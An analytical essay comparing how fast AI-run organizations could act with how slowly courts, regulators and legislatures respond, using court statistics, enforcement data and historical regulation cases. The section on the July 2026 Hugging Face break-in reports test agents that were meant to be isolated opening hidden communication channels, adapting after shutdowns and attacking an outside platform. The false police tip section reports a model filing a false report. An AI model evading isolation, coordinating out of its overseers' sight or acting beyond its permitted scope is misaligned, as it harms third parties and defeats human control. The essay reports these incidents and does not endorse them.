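# AI-Run Organizations and the Speed of Courts, Regulators and Legislatures

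## The argument from speed and the legal timescales it compares

Courts, regulators and legislatures deal with corporate misconduct over months, years and sometimes decades. AI systems already do part of the work inside many companies, and they may eventually make and carry out most of a company's everyday decisions. Here, "AI-run organization" means any company or other body run this way, whoever owns it. The argument from speed is that if such an organization can plan, restructure and act within hours, the legal checks on ordinary companies may come too late to matter.

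The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, sued Stanford International Bank in 2009 over a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026). The final judgment, for $14.9 billion, came in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, more than 15 years after the SEC filed, as the law firm Debevoise (2026) noted. If a bank's AI systems decided in the morning to move depositors' money into a new company and finished by evening, a lawsuit over the transfer would take no less time. At one decision every six hours, the bank could make more than 21,000 further decisions between the complaint and the judgment.

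Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Legal institutions have kept firms in check because they moved at roughly the pace of firms.
2. AI-run organizations will act far faster than firms run by people.
3. Courts, regulators and legislatures cannot answer them in time.
4. Nobody can undo what such an organization does in the interval, and the prospect of punishment will not deter it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) states nearly all of the argument from speed. It describes a feedback loop in which a person knows the law, acts, bears the consequence and adjusts. The paper argues that the loop also closes for a corporation, because a human performs each of its acts and the board supervises those humans at human speed. It argues that the loop does not close for an AI agent, a system that picks and takes actions without a human approving each one. Liability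 falls on some responsible person after the act, that person cannot watch every act as it happens, and a later sanction has "no demonstrated effect on the AI agent's next act". The paper offers the loop mainly as an illustration. It proposes new legal infrastructure and lists empirical validation among the open questions, so it is more useful as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

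Premise 2 needs a more concrete example. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up founder who hands market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to a team of AI agents, which then work without human oversight. In doing so, they may breach a website's terms, infringe someone's patent or mislead investors. The example shows how such an organization could break the law, but Kolt does not say how quickly. The same article also gives a reason to doubt premise 3, which holds only if the institutions stay slow, or at least speed up much less than the firms do. AI agents may come to help write, administer and enforce the law, which would speed up the institutions as well.

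People sometimes answer this worry by pointing out that societies have lived with artificial agents for centuries. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AI's" in his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, though he too thought that true AIs would change too fast for the law. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that the comparison fails on speed, because a corporation thinks no faster than the people in it, while an AI might act before people or corporations can react. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives an example: no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute.

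### Measuring the gap

An organization's *decision cycle* is the time it needs to notice something, decide what to do and do it. A board that reviews prices once a month has a cycle of about 30 days for prices, and may have a much longer one for mergers.

*Response time* is the time between a harmful act and an effective legal response, and it has three parts. Detection lasts until someone with the power to act learns of the harm. Decision lasts until an official or a judge decides what to do about it. Enforcement lasts until the order takes effect, so that the conduct stops or the money is paid.

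A current case shows how these parts add up. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued on November 16, about four months later, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled, and any enforcement is still to come.

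The *speed ratio* is response time divided by decision cycle:

speed ratio = (detection + decision + enforcement) ÷ decision cycle

The ratio of legal response time to the time an organization takes to act gives the number of actions the organization can take before a court, regulator or legislature responds to the first. It makes sense to compute this ratio for a particular kind of action, because a firm that changes its prices hourly may still take a year to move its headquarters.

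### Control before the act and after it

The speed ratio matters most for *after-the-fact control*, a legal response that follows an act, such as damages, a fine, a prosecution or an order to undo the act. It matters less for *advance control*, which applies before the act, such as a licence, a waiting period or a limit built into a system. If a firm lacks the licence it needs to take deposits and is actually prevented from taking them without it, it makes little difference whether the firm makes decisions monthly or hourly.

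Competition law has examples of both, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, set them side by side. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running price cartel. In a case about container shipping, it found that the lines were signalling future price rises to one another through public announcements. It imposed no fine there and instead made the companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions. The fine dealt with years of past conduct, while the publishing rule took away a means of colluding in future. (The second remedy also came out of an investigation, so a regulator may have to be slow once before it can be early.)

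Idowu and colleagues argue that a developer could evade a sanction on an AI agent called "Model A" by changing one percent of its parameters and redeploying it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. They treat this as an open problem and do not report a case of it. A fine on the company that owns the model would avoid this problem, as long as the company still exists and can pay.

Courts act mostly after the fact. Once someone brings a dispute, they establish what happened and then award damages, impose a penalty or order a party to reverse what it did. The main exception is that they can issue temporary orders while a case is pending. Regulators license firms and set standards in advance, but also investigate and fine firms afterwards. Legislatures write general rules and seldom deal with a single firm. A new statute, like a new agency rule, can take years, so a legislature helps against a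 fast-moving organization mainly through powers it created beforehand.

### How long courts and investigators take

US federal courts publish two easily confused medians for civil cases. The median time from filing to disposition, the end of a case by any route, including settlement and dismissal, was 6.9 months in the year to June 30, 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. This second measure ends on the day the trial begins, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3* (2025), so it excludes the trial itself and any appeal.

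Neither median describes a typical case of corporate misconduct. Prisoner petitions made up almost 30% of the civil filings behind the 6.9-month median, and antitrust suits about 0.2%. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025) covers 355,243 cases in the year to September 2025, of which only 1,462, or about one in 243, ended during trial. The median time to trial also varies widely by district. U.S. Courts (2026) put it at 18.8 months in the Eastern District of Virginia and 73.3 months in the Eastern District of California.

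The disposition median can also jump for reasons that have little to do with how fast judges work. It was 8.1 months in the year to June 2024, rose to 22.5 the next year and then fell to 6.9. In the year it rose, the number of pending civil cases more than three years old dropped from 261,163 to 124,112. The courts probably closed a large number of old cases that year, which raised the median. In June 2026, 26.2% of pending civil cases were still more than three years old.

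Before any of this, a regulator has to investigate. The averages for the SEC are old. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2019) reports that in fiscal 2019 the SEC took an average of about 24 months from the start of an investigation to an enforcement action, and more than 36 months where the target was a public company. The overall average is lower because it includes Ponzi schemes and other ongoing frauds, where the SEC goes to court early for a temporary restraining order. Because of such early action, the date of a final judgment, such as the one in the Stanford case, can greatly overstate how long a fraud ran unchecked. Financial Advisor's *SEC Faulted For Failing To Bring Timely Advisor Enforcement Actions* reported that the SEC's inspector general found an average of 25 months for cases against investment advisers in 2018. The agency brought 49% of those cases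 within two years, against a target of 65%.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been slower, at least on recently closed cases. Investigations that it closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to *FCA enforcement* by the law firm HSF Kramer. Another law firm, Ashurst, gives an average of 62 months for the 101 investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025. The FCA was also working through a backlog. It had 130 open enforcement operations in March 2025, down from 188 in 2023/24 (FCA 2025), and Ashurst expects the average to fall once the old cases are closed. The FCA has pointed to five recent investigations that reached a public outcome in under 16 months, but HSF Kramer responds that almost 60% of the open regulatory investigations had already passed 24 months.

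The table converts these durations into moves, for a firm that decides every 30 days and for one that decides every six hours.

| Stage | Months | Moves at one per 30 days | Moves at one per 6 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal civil case, filing to disposition (median, year to June 2026) | 6.9 | 7 | 840 | U.S. Courts |
| US federal civil case, filing to trial (median, year to June 2026) | 33.7 | 34 | 4,100 | U.S. Courts |
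| SEC investigation, start to action (average, fiscal 2019) | 24 | 24 | 2,900 | Sidley |
| SEC investigation of a public company (average, fiscal 2019) | over 36 | over 36 | over 4,300 | Sidley |
| FCA investigation (average, closed 2023/24) | 42 | 43 | 5,100 | HSF Kramer |
| FCA investigation (average, closed November 2024 to July 2025) | 62 | 63 | 7,500 | Ashurst |

Each row covers only part of the full response time. An SEC investigation of a public company followed by a federal lawsuit that goes to trial would take roughly 70 months, not counting the time to detect the misconduct or collect the money. This is a rough estimate for slow cases, because it adds an average and a median from different years, and a case that settles skips most of the lawsuit.

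These numbers are a problem for premise 1. A firm that takes a month over each decision can already make dozens of decisions before an investigation or a trial, so legal institutions have not acted as fast as firms. If they have kept firms in check anyway, much of the reason must be something other than speed. The obvious candidate is that managers foresee penalties and avoid them, which is roughly the loop that Blycha and colleagues describe. Investigations also harm firms long before they end. *Enforcement* (2026), a post from July 2026, criticizes "regulation by delay", in which the SEC leaves a matter open after the target has answered the proposed charges, and the practical consequences for the company continue. The complaint is about unfairness to companies, but it also implies that a firm can feel legal pressure years before any ruling.

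A weaker version of the first premise, that the gap has been tolerable so far but AI will make it much wider, is still defensible. Anyone who argues this way needs to explain why 4,100 moves would defeat a court when 34 did not.

### When a high ratio does harm

Suppose a regulator always responds to a harmful act in 30 days. A firm that makes a decision every 30 days has a speed ratio of 1, while a firm that makes one every six hours has a ratio of 120.

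Suppose next that both firms overcharge their customers by $10,000 a day until the regulator stops them. When harm arrives at a steady rate,

total harm = rate of harm × response time

and each firm's customers lose $300,000. The faster firm had 120 chances to decide something, but it did no more damage than the slow one. If the regulator gets its response time down to 15 days, the loss halves in both cases.

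The ratio starts to matter when harm comes from the decisions themselves. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is harmful and *d* the damage that a harmful one does. Then

expected harm = *p* × *d* × speed ratio

If one decision in ten costs customers $10,000, the slow firm does $1,000 of expected damage before the regulator answers and the fast firm does $120,000. If *p* is zero, the expected damage is zero at any ratio. For example, a shop that lawfully reprices its umbrellas 120 times in a month has a ratio of 120 but harms nobody. The formula also holds only if the chance of harm per decision stays the same as decisions get faster, which it might not. A firm that splits one large decision into 120 small ones could easily do less damage with each.

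Speed can also make a harmful scheme grow. The fast overcharging firm, for example, might use each decision to take 1% more than before. It would start at $2,500 every six hours, the same $10,000 a day as the slow firm, but by the end of the month it would be taking more than three times as much. Its total for the month would be about $575,000, against $300,000 for the slow firm, which never changes its rate. The ratio increases the harm here because each extra decision builds on the previous one.

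The steady-rate formula does not work when all the harm comes at once. If an AI-run bank sends its depositors' money beyond recovery in a single afternoon, cutting the regulator's response time from 30 days to one day prevents none of the loss. The same is true of a market collapse that lasts minutes, like the Flash Crash of 2010. In such cases the fast firm's other 119 moves hardly matter, and an advance control on the first one would prevent more harm than any plausible improvement in response time.

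## What an AI-run organization can do in hours

Whether an AI-run bank could transfer its deposits elsewhere in an afternoon depends on which parts of the job AI shortens. There are four separate reasons to expect AI-run organizations to act faster than firms run by people: an AI system can finish a single task sooner than a person, a firm can run many copies of the system at once, the copies can coordinate with little overhead, and they work through nights and weekends.

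### Where the speed comes from

Suppose a firm wants to check 2,000 contracts for clauses that would block the sale of a division. A lawyer who spends half an hour on each would need 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. An AI agent that spends three minutes on each and works without stopping would finish in 100 hours, or about four days. A hundred copies of the agent would finish in one hour. They would be 4,200 times faster than the lawyer because each copy reads 10 times faster, there are 100 of them, and they work at a rate of 168 hours a week instead of 40.

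If the firm hired 100 lawyers instead, it would have to find them, brief them and reconcile their answers, which might take longer than the reading. Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that people can pass on only some of what they know, and only slowly, while AI agents can exchange and process information almost instantly. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all the others, which it cannot do with an employee's experience.

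These advantages help with different corporate acts. Faster steps help most with planning, repricing and drafting contracts, where the product is text or numbers. Parallel copies help when a job splits into independent pieces, such as setting prices for 50,000 products, but do little for a negotiation in which each offer depends on the last one. Easier coordination speeds up the reassignment of work, because a new agent can start with everything the old one had on file, and makes a new subsidiary easier to staff. Working at all hours matters most for moving money and changing prices, which a firm can do on a Saturday night while its bank's managers and its regulator's staff are off work.

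Copying also has a drawback, which Hadfield and Koh point out: copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake, so their errors do not average out. Suppose 120 agents each make one decision, with a one in ten chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 12 decisions will be wrong, and rarely more than 20. If the agents always err together, there is a 90% chance that no decision is wrong and a 10% chance that all 120 are. The expected number of errors is 12 in both cases, but in the second a regulator would see no sign of a problem until all 120 decisions went wrong at once.

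Most of this is theory. Hadfield and Koh survey economic models and open questions, and they write more about how large AI-run firms might grow than about how fast those firms would act.

### What stays slow

AI does little to speed up work that depends on physical processes. Concrete takes just as long to set and ships take just as long to cross an ocean when an AI places the order, and a drug trial has to run long enough to show whether patients get better. Human counterparties also work at their own pace. If a lender's credit committee meets on Thursdays, a request has to wait until then, even if it took only four seconds to write.

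The firm also can't control bank settlement or company registration, but both are already quick. The Federal Reserve's FedNow service settles payments between participating American banks within seconds at any hour, though it caps the size of each payment. The Fed's main service for large transfers closes at weekends, and American share trades settle on the next business day. Delaware, where most large American companies register, will process a filing within an hour for an extra fee. An AI-run firm might therefore wait an evening or a weekend for these institutions, compared with a year for a construction project.

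### A restructuring, step by step

In an invented case, customers are suing an AI-run furniture retailer registered in Delaware over a bunk bed that collapses. The retailer's AI systems propose moving its profitable online shop into a new company with the same owner. The times below are rough estimates for this case.

| Step | Hours or weeks | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compare possible structures and choose one | Hours | AI work |
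| Draft the transfer agreements | Hours | AI work |
| Get the directors' approval | Hours | Delaware requires human directors, but they can sign without reading much |
| Register the new company | Hours | The state's expedited service |
| Transfer the software, brand and customer data | Hours | A contract between two companies with one owner |
| Reassign the AI agents to the new company | Hours | AI work |
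| Open a bank account for the new company | Weeks | The bank's checks on who owns it |
| Move the cash | Hours | Payment systems, once the account exists |
| Get consent from the lender and the landlord | Weeks | People with no reason to hurry |
| Move the human employees | Weeks | Notice periods and new contracts |
| Move the stock to another warehouse | Weeks | Trucks |

The slow steps are the basis of a good sceptical argument, that whole organizations speed up much less than their parts. Let *f* be the share of a project's original time that AI can shorten, and *s* the factor by which it shortens that share. Then

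overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Say the restructuring used to take ten weeks, six for planning and drafting and four for waiting on other people. If AI does the six weeks' work 100 times faster, in about ten hours, the project still takes just over four weeks. That is about 2.5 times faster overall, and even instant planning and drafting would barely improve it.

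The sceptics are probably right about the restructuring as a whole, but by the end of the first day the retailer could have moved its software, brand and customer data out of the company that the injured customers are suing. Those assets may be worth more than the warehouse and lease left behind. Moving the cash takes longer because the new company needs a bank account, unless the owner registered a spare company and opened an account for it the year before. An organization that prepares the slow steps in advance can look idle for months and then do the rest in an afternoon.

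### Trials of AI-run businesses

The best-known trial, Project Vend, tested judgement more than speed. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs did the restocking. It sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Newer models with better tools did better in a second phase later that year.

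Claude Sonnet 3.7 is far behind the models of late 2026, so its losses are poor evidence of what an AI-run shop would earn today. The more informative result is that the model could change a drink's price immediately but still needed a person to put the drink in the fridge.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and it describes what they did as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. The agents were not running a business, but the incident is the best-documented case of a large group of agents acting together and of how long everyone else took to respond.

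Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) compiles the early dates from a talk OpenAI gave in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack itself. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it worked with the safety group Redwood Research. Hugging Face, the victim, gives its account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cover the announcement and the legal steps.

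| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages on an internal OpenAI system | – | Willison |
| July 4 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI deletes the messages and fixes the flaw | – | Willison |
| July 8 | Agents find another way to communicate | – | Willison |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 | METR |
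| July 12 | The attack starts to wind down | 1 | METR |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing whose agents were behind it | 5 | Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI learns that its own agents were responsible | 9 | Willison |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the incident | 10 | Boone |
| August 26 | METR publishes its investigation | 46 | METR |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 81 | Xinhua |
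| November 16 | California sues | 128 | Xinhua |

This incident shows both parallel copies and easy coordination. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. More than 50 had found the message board within a few hours of the first message. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), when one agent worked out a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. But the coordination was imperfect, and the same agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

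Hugging Face found that the intruders had spread through its systems over the weekend of July 11, and it detected them the following week. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend helped the attackers.

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported by Xinhua. The state sued 128 days after the attack began, about 50 times the length of the intrusion. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16, and the public knew who was responsible by July 21. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from investigating and deciding whether to sue, rather than from detecting the attack.

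Even an attorney general who sued within a week would have been too late to stop the attack. METR links its end to the termination of many agents' runs on July 12, but could not establish why so many stopped at once. A quicker response might have affected OpenAI's later conduct, which is what the suit targets. It asks for orders to change the company's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

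OpenAI had better chances to prevent the break-in. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. California, which is suing OpenAI, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone. On July 4, OpenAI shut down the agents' first means of communication, but agents had found another within four days. This was the company's own control, with no court or regulator involved, and it failed because the agents adapted so quickly.

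For the inquiry, METR had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which it called often unreliable, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. A firm that wants 1,000 agents on a problem has to pay for all of them, so its budget limits how fast it can work even when it has nothing to wait for.

### A false tip to the police

In another incident that month, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website on July 18 saying it might have information about an unsolved murder, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The company notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

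Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of incident and others, some on government websites, and rates their real-world impact as minimal. The delay probably came from the volume of activity and had little to do with the model's speed, since a person can fill in a web form in a few minutes. A company whose agents visit thousands of random pages has to find the one act that matters among a great many small ones. Some of this information may never become public unless a regulator demands it. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

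### Forecasts of automated corporations

None of these cases involves an organization run entirely by AI, so there are only forecasts of what one could do. Hadfield and Koh note that OpenAI divides AI development into five stages. The third is agents that can work for several days on a user's behalf, and the fifth is AI that can function as an entire organization. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which, as coordination costs fall, an economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. A regulator would then have fewer firms to watch, but each could do more damage.

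One fictional history, told from the year 2041, describes a more gradual transition. Companies automate one task at a time, people check the results less and less, and the first firms without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Most countries still require human directors in 2041, but the directors increasingly let AI do the work. Most regulators adopt the technology later than the firms do, yet the automated firms cause less harm that people can sue over than the human-run firms they replaced. The story explores one possible future and is not meant as a prediction, so it cannot count as evidence for premise 2. It does show that it is possible to imagine slow regulators and fast firms without a collapse of legal control.

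How long people stay involved will depend partly on how much time and money their checking takes. A manager who spends ten minutes on each decision can approve 48 in an eight-hour day. If the firm's agents propose 1,000 a day, it has to hire 20 more managers, slow the agents down or let some decisions through unchecked. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible arrangement. A competitive firm would be tempted to do the same, although an error in a fact-check does much less harm than an error in a merger.

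Forecasters of automated AI research argue over a version of Amdahl's law. If a laboratory gained many more and much faster researchers but no more computer chips, the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments. The usual reply is that they would redesign the experiments to need fewer chips. Ordinary firms also work around bottlenecks. Engineers at the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic had to wait months for suppliers to make parts for designs they were ready to try, so the company bought its own manufacturing equipment. AI-run firms would have a stronger reason to remove whatever holds them up, because each week of waiting would delay more decisions. The delays they could not remove are those that somebody else has the right to impose, such as the wait for a lender's consent or a licence.

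## How long rules take to catch up with new kinds of business

A firm has to wait for a licence only if a law already requires one, and new kinds of business often start before any such law exists. Premise 1 of the argument from speed is that legal institutions kept firms in check by moving at roughly the same pace. This has to hold for rule-making as well as for lawsuits and investigations, but the evidence from steamboats to AI suggests that rule-making has not kept pace with firms.

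### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology and business practice to change faster than the rules that govern them. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that the gap was widening because technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some activities would fall under outdated rules, and others would have no meaningful oversight.

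A rule can go out of date even when its drafters know the facts will change. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives the example of American smog law. Congress tied its clean-up requirements to one ozone standard, although under the same statute the Environmental Protection Agency must update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd.

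David Collingridge described a different difficulty, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the harm, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma seems to be distinct from the pacing problem, though a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog calls it "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with an implied case for controlling technologies early. Even a parliament that could pass any law overnight, and so had no pacing problem, wouldn't have known what to put in a steamboat law on the day the first steamboat sailed.

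The delay in making rules for a new kind of business is a separate problem from how fast a single firm acts. An AI-run bank that moves its deposits away in an afternoon uses ordinary payment systems and company law, and laws against hiding assets from creditors are centuries old. Its depositors already have the rules they need, but may not have a remedy that works in time. By contrast, Congress did not pass an effective safety law for steamboats until 1852, although their engines had nearly reached their final form by the end of the 1830s and changed only gradually afterwards.

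### Steamboats, railways, oil and shares

Steamboats were the first business that the US government regulated for safety. One historian estimates that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts how Congress mostly reacted to single disasters. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers soon failed. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. A safety bill failed in 1832, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety act within three months.

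Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 act had no measurable effect on explosions or deaths. Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that owners paid per inspection, and the act gave no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. The 1852 act created a federal inspection service, required engineers and pilots to have licences, and required a yearly test of each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act passed. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the higher figure probably includes other waters or other kinds of accident.

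The 1852 act probably did a lot of good, but steamboats had already been getting safer without it. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, credits the new inspectors with cutting explosions by 80% within five years. But explosions per mile travelled had fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852, with no effective regulation. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that kept working. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and found that the actual explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged a bit under 40% of the projection.

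Railway regulation followed a similar course. Railways gave secret rebates to large shippers and often charged more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. Illinois began regulating rail rates in 1871, and the House of Representatives passed a federal bill in 1874, but it did not become law. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates for journeys across state lines. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act just over three months later. The commission it created turned out to have no power to set rates, and Congress gave it that power only in 1906.

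Standard Oil's owners put their companies under a single trust in 1882, when they controlled most American oil refining. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed such combinations in general terms. An Ohio court ordered the Ohio company out of the trust in 1892, and by 1899 the owners had regrouped under a New Jersey holding company. The federal government sued in November 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup in May 1911. Economists still disagree about how much consumers lost in the meantime, since kerosene became cheaper over much of the period.

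Kansas began screening sales of shares and bonds in 1911, and other states copied it, but sellers could get around state laws by selling across state lines. The stock market crashed in October 1929. A House committee reported in 1933 that about half of the $50 billion in securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. In May 1933, Congress passed the Securities Act, which requires companies to disclose their finances when they sell securities to the public. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission a year later.

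The table gives the shortest and longest lags that someone could reasonably claim for each case.

| Business | Harm in the interval | Shortest lag | Longest lag | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | About 3,270 deaths, 1816–1848 | Under 3 months (*Moselle* explosion to 1838 act) | 36 years (first counted deaths, 1816, to 1852 act) | Repeated disasters |
| Railways | Rebates and discriminatory rates | Just over 3 months (Supreme Court ruling, 1886, to 1887 act) | 35 years (Illinois law, 1871, to federal rate-setting, 1906) | A ruling that left interstate rates to Congress |
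| Standard Oil | Control of most oil refining | 4.5 years (federal suit, 1906, to breakup, 1911) | 29 years (trust, 1882, to breakup) | A federal lawsuit |
| Securities | About $25 billion of worthless securities | 12 weeks (new president, March 1933, to Securities Act) | 23 years (Kansas law, 1911, to 1934 act) | The crash and the 1932 election |

Almost any law looks slow when counted from the first injury and quick when counted from the last disaster before it. It is fairer to count from the date a legislature first considered a bill, because by then its members knew there was a problem. By this measure, Congress took 14 years to pass a steamboat law and 28 to pass one that worked. The equivalent figures for railways are 13 and 32 years, counting from the bill that the House passed in 1874.

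The choice of end date affects the measured delay just as much. Steamboats and railways each got a weak law first and a strong one more than a decade later, so counting only to the first law would miss about half of the delay in both cases.

### How long US agencies take to write a rule

A statute usually leaves the details to an agency. In the United States, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to comment, considers the comments and publishes a final rule. Many scholars of administrative law believe this process has become "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies take too long to make rules or avoid making them.

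*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) used 40 years of rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and protects endangered species, to test whether rulemaking had ossified, or become slow and difficult. Until 1975 the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and 90% within a year. From 1976 to 1990, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified, it finished only 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took about two years to finish 90%.

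The department clearly took longer to make rules, but it issued over 50% more of them a year in the later period and finished about 88% of its proposals in both periods. Only 17 rules, less than 1%, took five years or longer. Some of the extra time may have gone into better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a typical rule from 1959, the agency responded to public comments in one sentence, saying only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In a 1986 rule about signs and structures in a park near the White House, the response to comments ran to nearly 6,000 words.

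Pierce objects that these figures omit the years an agency may spend on a rule before proposing it. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found an average of 4 years of work before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce infers that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years. That inference is doubtful, because a limit on toxic emissions needs much more technical work than a rule about park signs.

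The objection that ossification affects only important rules is more convincing. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, but only about 100 have large economic effects, and these are the rules companies fight over. Pierce cites a car safety rule that took almost twenty years and a 1985 report that found the EPA had met only 17% of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. But Pierce admits that nobody has measured how long the whole process took for a large sample of important rules.

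Other studies mostly side with the sceptics. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), by the same two scholars as the Interior study, looked at every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements might speed rules up at first, though the effect seemed to fade or reverse for proposals that dragged on. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that the thesis rests on anecdotes, such as a worker safety rule that sat with White House reviewers for three years. Yackee and Yackee's *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that those agencies issue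 plenty of rules, though the leaders may overstate their own productivity.

The two sides are largely talking about different rules. Ordinary rules take months to a couple of years, and contested rules take much longer. A rule on how AI may run companies would almost certainly be contested, so the EPA's average of five and a half years is probably the better guide. A firm that makes a decision every six hours would make about 8,000 decisions in that time, and one that decides monthly would make 66.

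### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a legislature can take even when it starts early. Apart from bans, its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Some of these do sensitive work such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and others are safety parts of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Their providers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

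| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| July 27, 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties enters into force | 63 |
| August 2, 2026 | Original date for high-risk uses such as hiring | 63 |
| December 2, 2027 | New date for these uses | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned | 87 |

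Negotiating the act took just over three years. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months into the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add some. More delay followed the vote. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, explains that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The SEC similarly took years to get running the audit trail of share trades that it ordered after the Flash Crash.

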